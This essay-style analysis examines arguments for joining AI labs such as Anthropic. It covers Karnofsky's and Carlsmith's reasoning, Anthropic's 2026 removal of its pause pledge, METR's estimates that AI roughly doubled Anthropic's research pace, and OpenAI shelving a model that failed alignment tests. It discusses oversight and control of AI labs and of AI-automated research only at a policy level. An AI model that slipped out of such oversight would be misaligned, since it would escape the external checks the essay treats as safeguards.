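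A commenter on Rogero's essay objected that if labs had a 20% chance of building a safe superintelligence, a recruit who raised it to 20.01% would have done something extraordinary. Another commenter supposed that nonprofit researchers, given enough time, had an 80% chance of solving the problem themselves. If the two chances are independent, the lab's success matters only in the 20% of cases where the nonprofits fail, while the nonprofits' success matters in the 80% where the lab fails. The recruit would therefore do net harm by speeding AI up enough to cut the nonprofits' chance by more than 0.0025 percentage points, a quarter of the lab's 0.01-point gain. The first commenter didn't find such numbers realistic. They were invented, and the threshold for net harm would be much higher if the nonprofits' chance were much lower than 80%.

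### Carlsmith's reluctant yes

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (3 November 2025), Joe Carlsmith explained why he was making a similar move. Carlsmith, a philosopher, had worked at Open Philanthropy since 2019. He was going to help design the document that describes how Anthropic's model, Claude, should behave.

Carlsmith agrees with Karnofsky about the prisoner's dilemma, for much the same reason, but is blunter about the danger. He thinks the technology Anthropic and others are building has at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone. He also thinks that no developer has an adequate plan for superintelligence, and that the only viable reason to try to build it is that someone else will do so anyway.

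Karnofsky still thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, though he is less sure than he would like to be. The AI industry seems worse to him when he imagines it without Anthropic. He notes that this comparison must include what Anthropic's staff would otherwise be doing, which might be valuable safety work elsewhere. He also thinks a person can do good at a harmful organisation if their own work pushes hard enough in a better direction. That is a reasonable defence of a safety researcher, but a much weaker one of an accountant or a salesperson, whose work mostly helps the company do more of what it already does.

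Carlsmith distrusts any case for Anthropic that relies on the company doing the right thing even when that would cripple its business. He thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the AI race unilaterally, and wishes he were more confident that it would.

Commenters on LessWrong asked why Carlsmith was accepting shares in a company whose risks he might have to judge. Carlsmith replied that the conflict was real, but he would take the shares for now, partly to give money away and partly for his own security and for his family, and might give them up later. One Anthropic employee said the value of their shares had almost no effect on their decisions, and another commenter answered that people don't notice everything that influences them. The employee thought colleagues and a secure, prestigious job were stronger sources of bias. An employee also reported that Anthropic matches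 early staff's donations three to one, on up to half their equity. Giving shares away reduces the pull of personal wealth, but donors still have a reason to want the company to prosper, because their shares would then fund larger donations.

### What had changed since 2023

In 2025, Karnofsky still thought that slower AI progress would be better, other things being equal. He still based the case for a lab on how it compares with its competitors, thought it was hard for a lab to lead while being careful, and gave great weight to personal fit.

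In 2023 Karnofsky had refused to recommend a particular lab, but in 2025 he praised Anthropic by name and thought it should care a lot about winning. He had also called it reasonable to think that ordinary lab jobs do more harm than good, but now he had trouble understanding why anyone saw the race as a coordination problem. These are separate views, since someone can reject the idea that the race is a prisoner's dilemma and still think that speeding up AI does more harm than a careful lab does good.

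Above all, Karnofsky thought Anthropic had shown that a company could be a leader and put safety first at the same time. Its success with customers and investors supports the claim about leadership, but the claim about safety is harder to establish because the measures he praised were mostly ones he considered cheap. He cited no decision as costly as his 2023 example of refusing to release a very profitable system.

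He had also become more positive about ordinary jobs. Near the end of the interview, he said people could help a good AI company succeed on the business side, and he singled out Anthropic's legal team as important. He acknowledged that others could debate whether this was good, but said he had been making much of the argument for it.

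## Anthropic's dropped pause pledge and the speed of AI research in 2026

Karnofsky's case for joining Anthropic depends on a lab being able to stay careful while it leads, and on the people who join it speeding AI up only slightly. People could check both premises against events in 2026. In February, in a policy revision that Karnofsky led, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it couldn't make its models safe enough. In November, outside researchers estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research.

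### What Anthropic promised before and after

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause whenever a model became able to do something dangerous, such as help people make biological weapons, and the matching safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless it had adequate safeguards, as Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), an analysis for the research centre GovAI.

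An escape clause in a footnote at first covered only extreme emergencies, such as a clearly bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. A broader second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach a dangerous level of ability without equivalent safeguards.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do to keep the risk low. Anthropic says it can't commit to the industry list unilaterally. The two lists differ most for AI that can automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that every developer of such a system protect it against even well-resourced attackers and argue convincingly that it has no dangerous goals. Anthropic itself promises ambitious research on security, central records of all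 critical development work, systematic tests of how its models behave, and published reports on the results.

Anthropic kept a duty to delay in two situations, both involving models that could fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year. If Anthropic is about to have such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model can make that case, Anthropic will delay until it can too. Neither duty applies when a careless competitor is close behind. Karnofsky thinks Anthropic is roughly in that position, which would make the remaining promises unlikely to take effect soon.

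Anthropic didn't weaken any safeguards already in place. It also promised a public list of nonbinding safety goals and a report every three to six months on the risks of its models. If it goes ahead with a dangerous model partly because competitors' models are dangerous anyway, it has to explain that reasoning and get approval from its board and the trust that helps oversee the company.

### Why Karnofsky wanted the change

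According to Anthropic (2026), the old policy had three problems. First, the company often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial hadn't shown that the risk was high. Second, governments had moved more slowly than it had hoped. Third, a single company might be unable to meet the higher security standards without government help.

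Karnofsky had started pushing for the revision in February 2025, soon after he joined. Anthropic's leaders thought the company had a reasonable chance of reaching, within about two years, AI abilities that would require protection against state-backed thieves. He saw no way to build that protection in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or accepting restrictions that would slow the company as much. But he didn't think Anthropic should do either alone. He expected that, in the political climate of early 2026, a lone pause would make the company look deluded and help its competitors.

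Karnofsky also thought the old rules distorted the company's judgement. If admitting that a model is dangerous would force a company to stop, its staff have a reason to conclude that the model is safe. He preferred goals that were ambitious but achievable. His best example was again Constitutional Classifiers, which required many departments with other priorities to cooperate. He credited the policy with getting them to do so. He accepted that a company might one day be right to pause alone, but doubted that anyone could specify the conditions in advance.

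This is a good argument against a badly designed rule, but it is less help in deciding whether a lab can stay careful while leading. The Company X argument depended on a lab staying careful under commercial pressure. By 2026 Anthropic could see that it might lose its place at the front if it kept its most demanding promise, and it withdrew the promise. Karnofsky openly wants the company to weigh safety against the cost to its business, because he thinks a company that gave business almost no weight would fall behind and set an example nobody else would follow.

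Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later came to view it more favourably. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred honesty about that to a promise the company wouldn't keep. But they also thought dropping the pledge made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, since breaking a public promise would have hurt its reputation. They worried that other companies would weaken their own promises without publishing more in return.

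### The people who had relied on the pledge

One LessWrong member said Anthropic employees had told them more than a dozen times that the company's old scaling policy bound it in advance. The member had asked about what they saw as an earlier promise not to push AI capabilities forward. According to the member, the employees called that promise vague at best and said the scaling policy was the explicit commitment to hold the company to. Another commenter thought people had made career decisions because of the policy.

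Karnofsky replied that such complaints were probably partly true, but that he had seen surprisingly few details of who had promised what and who had made important plans as a result. He couldn't remember coming across a case. He said he had always presented these commitments mainly as a route to regulation, and had expected a new kind of policy to change fundamentally. But he wished the original policy had sounded less like a unilateral promise.

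The member is recalling private conversations, but the wording of the old policy makes the account easy to believe. The escape clause supports Karnofsky, although few people would have looked for it in a footnote. Both can be right, because Karnofsky may have spoken carefully while his colleagues did not. Job-seekers had some warning, since he said in an October 2025 interview that he wanted the next version of the policy to drop such promises.

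### Two descriptions of the race

In that interview Karnofsky denied that the race to build AI was a prisoner's dilemma, and said he had trouble seeing why anyone thought it was a coordination problem. Four months later Anthropic justified its new policy by citing "a collective action problem". It argued that if one company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Williams and Freund agree that this problem exists.

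Anthropic and Karnofsky differ more in their wording than in their reasoning. Anthropic's argument requires only that no company can make the world safe by itself. This can be true even if some competitors have no wish to slow down, so the argument doesn't depend on a prisoner's dilemma. Karnofsky defended the policy while still denying that the race was a prisoner's dilemma, and both arguments are reasons against one company pausing alone.

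In a true prisoner's dilemma, however, developers would race only out of fear of one another, and they might stop if each promised to stop when the others did. A government would have to stop a developer that wants to race. Karnofsky expected little from Anthropic's remaining promises about competitors, which he saw mainly as a signal of its intentions. That leaves regulation, and Williams and Freund thought Anthropic had done less to promote it than its own argument required.

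A LessWrong commenter pointed out that a company's caution isn't permanent. If a cautious developer moves as fast as it can to keep up with a reckless one, there is little reason to go on calling it cautious. This matters to recruits because the case for joining Anthropic depends on how it differs from its competitors, and that difference shrinks under pressure the more its conduct depends on theirs.

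### What the labs did in the autumn

By November Anthropic was close to the situation the old pledge had been meant for. Its policy now had a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which Cotra explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). The company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. People at the company had understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed theft at a similar point, but version 3.0 had turned that requirement into a recommendation for the industry.

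Anthropic still slowed down after dropping its pledge. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It had also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continued. The slowdown is some evidence for Karnofsky's argument that a company could act responsibly without a rigid rule. But Anthropic set the length and terms of the delay itself, and nobody outside the company can require it to slow down again.

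Twelve days earlier the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" (The Next Web, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, 2026). The signers accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the dropped pledge. The center counted over 1,000 signatures within a week. Some signers were safety researchers and others wanted AI to advance faster, so they probably had different complaints. The number of signatures is better evidence about Anthropic's reputation than about its conduct, but Karnofsky hopes careful companies will win the competition for talent, and that depends partly on reputation.

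OpenAI, which critics of lab jobs had often considered the worse choice, also gave something up when it shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The decision resembles Karnofsky's 2023 example of refusing to release a profitable system, but OpenAI's loss was limited because it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The decision also makes the companies harder to compare, since a recruit can no longer assume that only Anthropic would hold back a product.

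In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. He said that talking to METR was the job. Whichever account is right, the case is evidence against plans that depend on influencing a company from inside, because the company decides what its safety staff may tell outsiders and can dismiss them if it thinks they have gone too far.

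### How much AI is speeding up Anthropic

A small METR team spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, as Lorica recounts in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The team examined test results for released and unreleased models, data on computing power and staffing, and employee surveys, and it interviewed about 15 people. It estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic had been improving its models on well-defined tasks roughly twice as fast as before.

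The estimate runs from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when models from other labs are included. Tasks with clear answers may also be a poor guide to more complicated work. From public models alone, one could argue that there had been one sudden jump and otherwise steady progress, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), but the results from unreleased models don't fit that account.

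METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. It tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half. When AI makes researchers faster, a company has a reason to buy more computing power for their experiments, and Tadepalli counts the effect of that extra power separately. METR and Tadepalli disagree about how to divide the credit between AI and computing power. Neither estimate isolates the contribution of people who joined Anthropic because they worried about safety.

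Outsiders can't fully check the finding. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This shows a limit of Karnofsky's idea that a leading lab can help by telling the world what it learns, since the best evidence of danger may also help competitors.

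Still, Anthropic let METR publish its conclusions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed its early warning threshold. Williams and Freund had complained that Anthropic would largely assess its own work under the new policy, but in this case an outside reviewer assessed it and disagreed publicly.

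### What one more employee adds

Cotra explains why a doubled pace implies a much larger boost to the researchers. AI progress comes from better methods and more computing power. If computing power keeps growing at the same rate, methods have to improve about two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes labour and experiments. If these matter about equally, labour has to rise by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra's rough guess for the current boost is ten times. She doubts that any amount of hiring could have given Anthropic the same speed-up.

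That supports the view that a single recruit adds little, but the effect is easy to overstate. If AI makes every researcher ten times as productive, that includes the newcomer, whose share of the work is unchanged. The need for computing power does shrink that share. Tadepalli uses a formula in which progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 multiplied by computing power to the power 0.45. Adding one person to a field of 600 then raises progress by 0.55/600, so each year of work gains about 8 hours, instead of the 15 in the earlier illustration. The figure falls further if AI can do the newcomer's job unaided, and rises for the few people who decide what thousands of AI agents work on. Each hour may also matter more now, because less time may remain.

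Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks was a much larger act of restraint, but it also gained little time. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. That fits Karnofsky's claim that the world gains little when one company holds back. It also means the delay's value depends mostly on how Anthropic uses the time.

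Dividing the estimate by the number of staff doesn't give a valid figure for one employee. Anthropic's researchers keep working during the delay, whereas someone who turns down a job withholds years of work, unless the company hires somebody similar. Speeding up AI even slightly also does harm if the job achieves nothing else.

### Whether recruiting for safety sped AI up

The effect of one recruit is weak evidence about the effect of programmes that send hundreds of people into the field. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, published in March 2026, Asya Bergal, who funds such programmes at Coefficient Giving, urged more people to run them. She thought many recent hires at safety organisations, including Anthropic's safety teams, would do more good by bringing in others. In a 2023 survey of 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks or were likely to, 60% named a programme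 or organisation that her team funded among the four main influences on their careers. She cautioned that the sample wasn't representative and that respondents may have had her team's grants in mind.

A commenter on LessWrong worried that these programmes also supply people for capabilities work. Another replied with a hypothetical example in which 10,000 people work on capabilities and 1,000 on safety. If a programme adds 500 to each group, the ratio improves from 10:1 to 7:1. But the capabilities workforce still grows by 5%, which is a loss to anyone who thinks safety research needs time more than people.

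Actual programmes seem to do better than that. A commenter from MATS, which trains new safety researchers, reported eight alumni in safety jobs for every one in capabilities. The commenter guessed that one new safety researcher makes up for about 100 capabilities researchers, but said 10 wouldn't be an unreasonable figure. On either guess MATS does far more good than harm, but nobody in the exchange had measured how many capabilities researchers one safety researcher offsets.

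The same commenter also argued that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all grew, loosely speaking, out of efforts to get people to take the risks of AI seriously, and that if those efforts are to blame for the labs, they have probably done much more harm than good so far. Someone replied that the efforts should then also get credit for the whole movement concerned with catastrophic risks, without which the world might face the same dangers later but less prepared. The same person added that AI now attracts so much money and interest that new recruiting should speed it up far less than the early efforts did. Karnofsky had similarly distinguished the past from the present when he discussed a mass exit from the labs.

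80,000 Hours also recommends this kind of work. In *AI safety fieldbuilding*, it says public interest in language models explains some of the field's growth, but doubts that the field would have grown nearly as much without deliberate recruiting. If recruiting made that much difference, recruiters are also partly responsible for the recruits who went on to work on capabilities.

Faster progress also leaves recruits less time to become useful. One commenter on Bergal's post guessed that half of those who start on AI safety in the next year might never catch up with AI systems as researchers. Another participant had often seen people, even some students, do useful work within a year. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, extrapolated from Anthropic's figures that AI would lead the company's research by mid-2027. If that is roughly right, a junior engineer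 who takes a capabilities job to build career capital may have only a year or so to use it.
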